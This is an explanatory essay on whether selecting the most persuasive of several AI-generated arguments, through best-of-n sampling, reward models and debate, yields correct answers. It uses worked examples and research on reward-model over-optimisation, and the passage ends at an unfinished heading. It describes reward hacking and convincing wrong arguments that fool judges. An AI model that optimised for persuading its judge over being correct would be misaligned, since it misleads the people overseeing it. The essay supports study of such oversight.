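# Does choosing among self-generated arguments by persuasiveness track correctness?

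## What does it mean to choose among self-generated arguments by persuasiveness?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment at random according to computed probabilities. Asking a model the same question twice therefore usually produces two different texts. The reasons it gives vary, and sometimes the answer does too. Developers use this variation by having the model write several arguments, having a judge score them, and keeping the one with the highest score. The judge usually does not know the right answer, so the score reflects how convincing the argument is. Researchers disagree about whether the most convincing argument is also more likely to be correct.

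### Sampling, scoring and keeping the best

A rationale is the written argument a model gives in support of an answer. A well-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball when buying it with a bat comes to $1.10 and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer of 10 cents is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Suppose a model writes four rationales for this puzzle, and a judge who reads carefully but does not do the algebra scores each from 0 to 1. The rationales and scores are invented.

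| Draft | Rationale | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bat is a dollar, so the ball is whatever is left. | 10 cents | 0.35 |
| B | The total splits into a dollar for the bat and ten cents for the ball. Adding them back gives $1.10, so the answer checks out. | 10 cents | 0.90 |
| C | Call the ball's price x. The bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. | 5 cents | 0.75 |
| D | If the ball is 5 cents, the bat is $1.05, and that is a dollar more. | 5 cents | 0.65 |

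Draft B does well because it includes what looks like a check. The sum is right, but the check leaves out the difference between the two prices, which is 90 cents.

Keeping the highest-scoring draft is called best-of-n sampling. In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the model draws n responses independently for a prompt x, a function r gives each response y a score r(x, y), and the procedure returns the response with the highest score. With n = 4 and the scores above, it returns draft B. The procedure selects among the model's outputs without changing the model, and it requires generating n texts for each one kept.

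The judge can be a person, another model or, often, the same model that wrote the drafts. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had one model generate candidate answers and then verify them. Many developers use a reward model, which is trained to give a text a single score, usually from pairs of texts marked with the one people preferred. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the standard version only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A text that scores one point above another has about a 73% chance of being the preferred one. Other developers prompt a general language model to act as judge. An influential prompt of this kind, which Lambert reproduces, lists accuracy as one of six considerations, alongside creativity and level of detail.

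Some scoring methods are tied more closely to correctness than persuasiveness is. Developers can train a reward model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, or run a computer program against tests. But a judge with neither an answer key nor tests can assess only the text of the argument.

Persuasiveness is how likely an argument is to make the judge accept its answer, whether or not the answer is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured it by counting how often a judge sided with one model against another. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they then swapped which answer each model defended and averaged the results. Much of the measure's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does depend on the judge. Draft B would score near zero with a judge who did the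 algebra.

### Where developers do this

The most direct use is to pick an answer when somebody asks a question. In an early case, *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that browsed the web wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked one. Evaluators preferred the pick to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. That result measures preference, but other tests check the pick against known answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models rank 16 candidate responses and used the top one as the system's response on tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and code. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scorer and computing power equivalent to 256 samples per question. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

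Developers also filter training data this way. The model typically writes 10 to 30 or more responses to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developers train the model further on the top-ranked ones. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a variant for a recommender system, in which a model wrote several rationales leading to an item already known to be the right recommendation. Because plausible reasoning can still be poor evidence, the filter kept a rationale only if it was the most useful in its batch for predicting that item and led to a better prediction than using no rationale.

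A third use is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. This makes drafts like B more common in the model's later outputs, rather than selecting a single draft.

Debate is the fourth place where models' arguments are selected by persuasiveness. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced as a baseline. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge, who may question it, decides whether to believe it.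 Experimenters use best-of-n to strengthen the speeches. Khan and colleagues sampled 16 arguments per turn in their main runs and kept the one a separate model rated most persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, sampled four and had the debating model itself pick, since they suspected it was the strongest judge they had.

### What the choice can and cannot change

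These uses differ in what is still open when the judge picks, and the bat-and-ball drafts make the difference visible.

In fixed-answer selection, every draft defends the same assigned answer. If the model is assigned "10 cents", only drafts A and B are candidates. Best-of-n picks B, which raises the score from an average of 0.625 to 0.90. The answer is still 10 cents, because selection can only change how well the model defends it. Consultancy with selected arguments works this way, and so does each debater's preparation when considered alone.

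In open-answer selection, the judge scores all four drafts and the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. With the scores in the table, it returns 10 cents. If the judge had rated the equation in draft C slightly higher and given the draft 0.95, the system would have returned 5 cents. Most best-of-n selection at the time of use works this way. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. If each draft is right half the time, four independent drafts include at least one right answer about 94% of the time. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the judge may not select a correct solution even when one is available, as happened here with two correct drafts in the table.

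Two-sided selection keeps the strongest argument for each of two rival answers and shows the judge both. The judge must then choose between draft B, which argues for 10 cents, and draft C, which argues for 5 cents. The earlier scores do not determine this choice, because the judge now compares the drafts directly. Draft C uses the fact that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, which draft B leaves out. The judge may notice the omission or may continue to prefer B's simple sum.

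Kenton and colleagues also ran an "open" consultancy, which falls between these arrangements. In it, the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which resembles ordinary chatbot use more than arguing an assigned side does. But the model's own belief fixes the answer before any judge scores anything, so picking the best-worded version would still be fixed-answer selection.

### Three quantities that come apart

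Studies of selection report different measures of success that are easily confused. The accuracy of the selected answer is the share of questions on which that answer is right. The accuracy of the judge's verdicts is the share of times the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (or, when shown two answers, picks the right one). The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

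Suppose the judge in the example accepts any draft that scores 0.5 or more. It then rejects A and accepts B, C and D. Three of the four verdicts are correct, so its accuracy is 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 50%, because it accepts B, one of the two wrong drafts. The judge accepts 75% of the drafts when only 50% are right, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

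The next table adds selection. It gives the average result of keeping the top-scoring draft from each possible set of n of the four drafts.

| Drafts compared (n) | Kept answer is correct | Judge accepts kept answer | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The judge is the same in every row and would still be right about three of the four drafts. The pattern follows from the invented scores, and with C on top accuracy would have climbed instead. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, computes the gap for real models by the same kind of averaging, and also splits it into parts. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

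gap = (1 − a) × (false-positive rate) − a × (share of correct answers rejected).

For a single draft this gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0, or 25 points again. The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a, so it is small when a model is almost always right and makes few errors that could fool a judge.

The measures can also diverge in the other direction. If the scores stay the same but the judge accepts only drafts scoring above 0.95, all four drafts fail. Verdict accuracy drops to 50% and the false-positive rate is zero, but best-of-4 still returns draft B because selection depends on the order of the scores, not the acceptance threshold. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, similarly argues that training can raise a model's own accuracy without raising the judge's, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average. A gap of zero between the acceptance rate and the share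 of correct answers doesn't show that the judge is accurate either. A judge who accepted only drafts A and B would accept half the answers, and half the answers would be right, but every verdict would be wrong.

The set-up determines whether the accuracy of the defended answer or the accuracy of the judge's verdicts is informative. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters have the model argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so the defended answer is correct 50% of the time by design and only the accuracy of the judge's verdicts can vary. In two-sided selection, the judge's verdict is the final answer, so the two accuracies are the same. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues mainly report the accuracy of verdicts, while Arcadia Alignment reports the accuracy of the answer that remains after selection.

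### Two opposing expectations

One view is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they added that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The bat-and-ball problem shows why someone might believe it. A debater who says the ball costs 10 cents has to keep the judge from checking the price difference. An opponent can point out that a bat costing a dollar more would cost $1.10, making the total $1.20 instead of $1.10. The correct answer, 5 cents, has no such refutation. If debates generally go this way, rewarding whatever convinces the judge will tend to reward the truth.

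*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises an objection to the premise. Lying means defending what one believes to be false, but a model that argues for a wrong answer may well believe it. In that case it isn't lying, and it may argue as well as its opponent. Draft B reads like a mistake of this kind, in which the model believes its wrong answer.

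The opposing view is that selecting for persuasiveness produces convincing errors. Zhou argues that a judge without the right answer can assess only whether an answer looks correct, so some plausible wrong answers will always get through, and any process that favours what the judge accepts will select for them. Drafts A and B are equally wrong, but best-of-n discards the one whose error is easy to see and keeps the one whose error is hidden by a check. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar concern that models trained on questions that are hard to verify may become compelling faster than they become accurate.

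Both views can hold for the same judge, because they compare different things. The claim about lying compares true arguments with false ones, while the worry about selection compares the false arguments that survive selection with false arguments in general. The judge in the example gives correct drafts a higher average score (0.70) than wrong ones (0.625), but the winning draft is still wrong because best-of-n picks the draft with the highest individual score.

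## When does taking the highest-scoring argument raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

How much harm a few high-scoring errors do depends on how many drafts compete and on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### When truth and rhetoric are independent

The mildest case is a judge whose mistakes have nothing to do with whether an argument is right. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. Quality is how sound the argument is, and rhetoric covers everything else that moves the judge, such as fluency, confidence and length. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The judge is a weak one, with a correlation of only 0.3 between score and quality. Measured in standard deviations from the average,

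score = 0.3 × quality + 0.954 × rhetoric.

The second weight is √(1 − 0.3²), which keeps the standard deviation of the score at 1.

The highest of 16 independent scores is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A draft's expected quality is 0.3 times its score and its expected rhetoric is 0.954 times its score, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises quality by about 0.53 standard deviations and rhetoric by about 1.69, on average. A draft with exactly those values would beat 70% of drafts for quality and 95% for rhetoric. With 1,000 drafts, the highest score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which raises expected quality by 0.97 and expected rhetoric by 3.09.

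Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that a gain in score divides between true quality and independent noise in proportion to their variances. Here quality supplies 9% of the variance and rhetoric, which acts as the noise, supplies 91%, so the judge mostly selects for rhetoric, but quality still goes up. They conclude that if independent noise were a judge's only fault, true quality would always rise with the score.

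That conclusion may not hold if the error in the score doesn't follow a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is independent of true value, the effect of selection depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, selecting for higher and higher scores keeps raising true value. If it is heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error, and true value falls back to the average of unselected drafts, as if the judge were picking at random.

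Even in that case, selection does no worse than a random pick. As long as rhetoric is independent of quality, making a draft sounder can only improve its chance of winning. Best-of-n can push accuracy below that of a single draft only if the judge's errors depend on whether the argument is right. Kwa and colleagues found that one reward model's scores for 16,000 model-written texts looked roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light tails. However, they also thought that real errors probably do depend on quality.

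### Right and wrong arguments as two groups

An answer is usually either right or wrong, so we can drop the two-part score and compare the scores of correct and wrong arguments. Suppose 40% of a model's arguments are correct, and these always score 2. Of the wrong arguments, 5% score 3 because their errors are well hidden, as in draft B of the bat-and-ball example, and the rest score 1.

This looks like a good judge. It picks the correct argument over a wrong one 95% of the time, and its average score is 2 for correct arguments and 1.1 for wrong ones.

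Among all drafts, 3% are wrong and score 3, 40% are correct and score 2, and 57% are wrong and score 1. Best-of-n returns a correct argument when no draft scores 3 and at least one scores 2. The probability that none of n drafts scores 3 is 0.97^n. That figure includes the batches in which every draft scores 1, which have probability 0.57^n and contain no correct argument to return. Subtracting them gives

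accuracy = 0.97^n − 0.57^n.

| Drafts (n) | No draft scores 3 | Every draft scores 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 32% | 62% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | 78% |
| 6 | 83% | 3% | 80% |
| 16 | 61% | 0.01% | 61% |
| 64 | 14% | almost 0% | 14% |

At first the second term has the larger effect. Extra drafts quickly make it likely that the batch contains a correct argument, and accuracy doubles by n = 6. After that, extra drafts barely increase this likelihood, but each one adds another 3% chance of an error that outscores everything else. From 31 drafts on, selection is less accurate than taking the first draft, even though nearly every batch contains a correct argument (99.97% already do with 16 drafts).

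If this judge accepts any argument that scores 2 or more, its false-positive rate on unselected drafts is 5%. With n = 64, it accepts nearly every winning argument, and 86% of the winners are wrong.

A better judge delays the decline in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If only 0.5% of wrong arguments scored 3, a tenth of the earlier rate, the judge would prefer the correct argument in 99.5% of pairs. Best-of-n accuracy would then peak at 10 drafts instead of 6, at about 96%. It would decline much more slowly after that, but would still fall to 83% at 64 drafts and 5% at 1,000.

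### Tail competition

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, generalized this kind of example. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct draft scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Different properties of the judge matter in small batches than in large ones.

Going from one draft to two depends only on pairwise preference. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, and q the probability that the judge scores a random correct draft above a random wrong one. Two drafts are both correct with probability p², and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the judge picks correctly with probability q. The change in accuracy is therefore

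p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The change in accuracy is positive exactly when q is above one half. In the discrete example, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 22 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 40% to 62%.

When n is very large, the accuracy of best-of-n depends on the upper tails (the highest-scoring parts) of the score distributions for correct and wrong drafts. If each draft is correct with probability p, about np of the n drafts are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. Yano and colleagues compared the highest score in each group using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. For most continuous distributions, the maximum of a large sample has a predictable location and spread. As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the location for correct drafts exceeds the location for wrong drafts by an ever larger multiple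 of the spread, and approaches zero if the reverse happens.

The two conditions are separate, so they combine into four patterns.

| Judge prefers the correct argument in most pairs | Heavier upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct arguments | Rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong arguments | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| No | Correct arguments | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
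| No | Wrong arguments | Falls towards 0% |

In a borderline case, neither correct nor wrong arguments dominate the highest scores, and accuracy settles between 0% and 100%. If the scores follow bell curves, this requires correct and wrong arguments to have identical score distributions, so it should be rare.

The second row matters most here because judges are usually tested by counting how often they prefer the better of two texts. A judge can pass that test easily and still fall in the second row, as the judge in the discrete example does. Even in the first row, the error rate falls more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. A perfect judge errs only when none of the n drafts is correct, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. When scores are bell-shaped and more spread out for correct arguments than for incorrect ones, the error rate of best-of-n shrinks only as a power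 of n.

### The Gaussian case and its crossover point

Suppose the scores of correct arguments follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong arguments follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If μc is greater than μw, the judge prefers the correct argument in most pairs of one correct and one wrong argument. But as the number of arguments grows, the highest-scoring one becomes almost certain to come from the group with the larger standard deviation, and the means affect this limit only if the standard deviations are equal. So if correct arguments have the higher mean but wrong arguments have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises and then falls as the judge chooses among more arguments.

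The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean, where log is the natural logarithm. Yano and colleagues found where the wrong arguments catch up by setting the two maxima equal:

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover scale

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

The difference in spreads is squared inside an exponential, so small changes in it change n* enormously. With a gap of 1 between the means and σc = 1, n* is about 7 when σw is 1.5, about 3,000 when σw is 1.25, and about 5 × 10²¹ when σw is 1.1. Two judges that look almost the same on ordinary drafts can therefore differ greatly in how many drafts can be sampled before selection lowers accuracy.

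The crossover scale is approximate and can be far from the best number of drafts, although Yano and colleagues report that the two agreed well in their simulations. For example, when σw = 1.25 and 40% of drafts are correct, a numerical calculation shows accuracy peaking at roughly 65% with around 30 drafts. The formula puts the crossover at 3,000 drafts, where accuracy has fallen to about 54%.

Accuracy starts to fall well before the best wrong arguments score as high as the best correct ones. If wrong arguments average 0 and correct ones 1, drafts that score about 2.8 are the most likely to be correct, and above that score the likelihood falls. The two groups' best drafts score the same only at about 5. The formula leaves out p, the share of drafts that are correct, which affects how many chances each group has to produce a high score.

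### Over-optimisation in practice

Researchers measured the rise and fall before they had this explanation for it. They call the pattern reward-model over-optimisation or reward hacking, and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the best-known early study, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then selected texts by proxy score and measured their gold score. With stronger selection, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies produced the same rise and fall in the gold score.

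For best-of-n they fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model normally writes. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets the loss that eventually overtakes it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with the number of drafts, n, the decline can take many drafts. If the peak came at 16 drafts, the gain would disappear at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

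Their own variance rule implies that independent noise could not explain the fall. They attributed it mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the texts outside the range on which the proxy was trained, where its link with quality weakens. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training examples, and then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. But the gold score is also a model's output, so the experiment shows one model's scores diverging from another's, and extending that result to truth is an assumption.

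Training the judge on more data delays the fall in accuracy. In the theory of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and selecting more aggressively than that data supports risks over-optimisation. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), that 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%. For the smallest judge, their formula explained about 99% of the variation in the results, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than that it follows this exact formula.

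Yano and colleagues directly compared the scores of right and wrong answers. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, mostly in mathematics and programming. In 71% of cases, the correct responses had the higher mean score and the wrong ones had the larger spread, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. In another 18%, the correct responses had both the higher mean and the larger spread. In the remaining 11%, the wrong responses had the higher mean.

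The results are better than that 71% suggests. With one of the better judges, average accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at 32 drafts to 39.5% at 8,192, and was still rising. Accuracy fell only on a subset of problems, from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. Many of the other crossovers presumably require more drafts than the experiment used.

The 71% also calls for caution because a larger spread need not mean a heavier upper tail. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all six judges' scores for wrong answers were skewed towards the low end. Some of the extra spread came from answers that the judges rated as terrible, which are never selected. The Gaussian formula treats that spread as symmetric, so it probably overstates the danger on such problems.

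Results on robots are similarly mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used an imperfect verifier to choose among a robot's candidate actions. In one of the task groups selected for showing sharp declines, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Across all 60 cases, it rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with a perfect verifier.

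### Stopping early

The obvious reply is to take fewer drafts. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because nobody has labels for the drafts while sampling.

Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point from the scores alone. As drafts come in, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct arguments. If the curve with the lower mean is also wider, the method computes the stopping point, n*, from the fitted values. It stops sampling once the number of drafts reaches n*, but never before 32, and selects the highest-scoring draft.

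Early stopping reduced sampling more clearly than it improved accuracy. With 8,192 drafts planned and one of the judges, it used 32% fewer samples and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems where selection eventually did harm, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.6%. A fixed limit of 32 drafts would have given 19.0% on those problems, so the method was stopping far too late, as one would expect if n* usually lies beyond the peak. But accuracy over all problems was only 31.5% at 32 drafts.

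The method also depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one. When wrong arguments score higher on average but correct ones have the larger spread, more drafts would eventually help, so the rule stops too soon. This occurred in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the means cuts that to 0.4%, while leaving 57% of cases in which stopping could help. The problem might be more common when the judge is unfamiliar with the subject, and it would not be detectable from the scores alone.

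### Soft selection and hedging

Another response is to trust the top score less. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the prize, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Likewise, the highest-scoring draft is the one whose score is most likely to be too high.

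Soft best-of-n picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every draft has the same chance. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the discrete example, soft best-of-n raises accuracy when a deceptive argument scores highest, but can lower it when a correct one does. Suppose a batch of 16 contains one deceptive argument scoring 3, six correct ones scoring 2 and nine wrong ones scoring 1. Best-of-n always picks the deceptive one, while soft best-of-n with λ = 1 picks a correct one half the time. If the deceptive argument had scored 1 instead, best-of-n would always pick a correct one, and soft best-of-n would do so only 62% of the time. With a very large number of arguments and the best choice of λ, soft best-of-n is about 60% accurate. That is much better than the 14% of ordinary best-of-64, but worse than the 80% from stopping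 at six arguments.

Khalaf and colleagues use "hedging" to mean choosing a setting such as n or λ. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of drafts with both the judge's scores and the true rewards to find the setting at which stronger selection for high scores stops raising the true reward. In the discrete example, that setting would be between five and six drafts. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of drafts at random around a chosen average. It comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between scoring high and staying near the model's usual output.

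A synthetic test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a judge whose scores were misleading only in the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, well-tuned soft selection had about 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-n. In a second test, with trained judges, soft selection reached the peak true reward and did not fall afterward. When a judge's higher scores consistently went with lower true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the judge.

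HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true rewards for calibration. A stronger, more expensive judge could provide them by grading a sample, but people resort to persuasiveness when they lack such a trustworthy source of answers. A setting tuned on one set of questions may also be wrong for another.

The search also relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose arguments are correct only if their scores fall between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. Accuracy then rises and falls twice, from about 11% with one draft to 13% with two, 9% with 10, 54% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. The theorem holds when the link between score and truth reverses only once, as it does in the discrete example.

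Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt instead of using a single setting. Their method estimates the shape of the scores' upper tail, then selects aggressively when high scores are rare and more cautiously when many drafts score near the maximum, where they expect the judge's errors to do the most harm. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if the arguments in it are correct, and the combined scores don't show whether they are.

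### Penalising unfamiliar arguments

If judges fail mainly on texts unlike those they learned from, as Gao and colleagues suspected, it makes sense to mark such texts down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a text, using only typical answers from the language model. The network does this well for texts like the ones it trained on and badly for unusual ones. Its error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the selection rule becomes

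adjusted score = judge's score − λ × prediction error.

They tested it with a small, 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 drafts. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, then tested the method on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy at 512 drafts.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
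|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Judge's score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the adjusted score reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the judge's score alone at its best number of drafts, so the penalty did more than prevent the decline. On the two harder sets, choosing drafts by typicality alone (last row) worked better than combining typicality with the judge's score.

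In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the judge scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, orderly solution to a word problem, with the wrong final number. Their penalty for unusual answers moved it to 996th place. But the answer also didn't follow the formatting instructions, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unusual. The penalty would also lower the rank of a correct argument in an unusual form. Their proof that the method improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting.

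The penalty works against convincing errors that are unusual, but many convincing errors are common. Most people's first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is "10 cents", and draft B defends it in ordinary steps and language. A network trained on typical answers would probably not score the draft as unusual.

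## Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

Most people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem then find reasons for that answer that satisfy them, even though no sound argument for it exists. Many of them change their minds once another person explains why the ball costs 5 cents. If people generally examine other people's arguments more strictly than their own, persuasiveness is better evidence of correctness when someone other than the author judges the argument.

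### The argumentative theory

The best-known explanation is the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They use "reasoning" only for finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion. Most inferences, such as judging from a face that someone is angry, involve no reasons that the person making them is aware of. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning in this narrow sense evolved mainly so that people could convince others and assess others' attempts to convince them.

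Their argument starts from the claim that communication lasts only if it benefits both speakers and listeners. Listeners would stop listening if it left them worse off. Speakers can gain from misleading people, so listeners protect themselves by considering how much they trust the speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. But a listener who relies only on these checks will reject true and useful messages when they are surprising and come from someone she has no special reason to trust.

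An argument can persuade someone who wouldn't accept a claim on trust. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she can see why the advice makes sense. Martin gets his message across, and Sarah avoids a wasted trip. Mercier and Sperber conclude that the ability to produce and assess arguments persisted because of benefits like these.

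People should therefore behave differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker who wants to convince somebody has no use for arguments against his own claim, so he should look almost entirely for support. This tendency to produce arguments for what one already believes is called myside bias, or confirmation bias. The speaker also has little reason to work hard on his opening argument. Martin can't foresee every objection Sarah might raise, and it is easier to wait and answer the one she does raise. Sarah, as the listener, loses by accepting a bad argument and also by rejecting a good one, so she should be exacting but open to strong arguments against her own beliefs. Mercier describes people as "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments and "objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's.

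The main rivals are dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. On this view, reasoning exists to correct intuitive mistakes such as "10 cents", and it often fails because people don't make the effort. Mercier and Sperber think it seldom corrects intuitions because that isn't its main function. They accept that it sometimes helps a person thinking alone, just as human feet can run but are better suited to walking. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) calls their account the interactionist theory and treats reasoning as another intuitive process, specialised for exchanging reasons.

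The claim that people judge arguments better than they make them does not depend on this evolutionary explanation, and most of the experiments bear only on that claim.

### One-sided production

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports experiments from the 1980s on how people argue about everyday political and social issues. In one, 20 high-school students considered an issue with plenty of commonly known arguments on both sides. The experimenter asked them to list their thoughts to show what thinking well about the issue looks like, not to persuade anyone. They used about 10 of the 15 minutes they had, and all but one said this was enough. On average, they gave 3.45 arguments for their own side and 0.73 for the other.

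The interviewer then pressed the students for more arguments, including some for the other side, without giving any hints about the issue. The students added an average of 4.9 arguments for the other side, about seven times as many as they had given at first. They could have thought of these counterarguments earlier but had not looked for them.

The students with higher scores on a short IQ test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but no more for the other side (−0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero). These correlations are rough because they come from only 20 people. Practice in arguing gave a similar result in a larger group. After two semesters, 33 students in a debate class gave an average of one more argument for their own side and no more for the other. But a four-week course that made students argue against their own positions roughly doubled their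 other-side arguments, from 1.2 to 2.3.

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn studied how well people support what they believe. *Science as Argument* (Kuhn, 1993) describes interviews with 160 people, from their teens to their sixties, about why prisoners reoffend, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. The interviewers asked people for a theory and evidence for it, then asked what someone who disagreed might say.

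On average across the three topics, about 40% of people offered what Kuhn calls genuine evidence, which is distinct from the theory and bears on whether it is true. For example, reoffending might be more common where the supposed cause is present. Others gave "pseudoevidence", a plausible story of how the cause might produce the effect. One participant thought prisoners reoffend because they miss the attention and security of prison, and answered each request for evidence by describing that feeling in more detail. About 60% could name an alternative to their own theory. Some of the rest declined to try, including one who gave "I don't think I'm wrong" as the reason.

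*The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn* (Baron, 1992), a largely admiring review of Kuhn's book on the study, raised several doubts. The interviewers pushed people to take a position and then asked how they knew it was right, which may have made people seem more committed than they were. An explanation of how a cause produces its effect can also be real evidence. If someone claims that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, it matters whether living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets.

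Kuhn's participants may also have lacked facts. *Differentiating Theories from Evidence* (Barchfeld and Sodian, 2009) reports that when the psychologists Sarah Brem and Lance Rips asked participants to imagine the strongest evidence anyone could provide, 68% came up with genuine evidence. These objections make Kuhn's participants look more capable, but they hardly weaken Perkins's result, because his issues required only common knowledge and people produced the missing arguments as soon as somebody asked for them.

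### The selective laziness experiments

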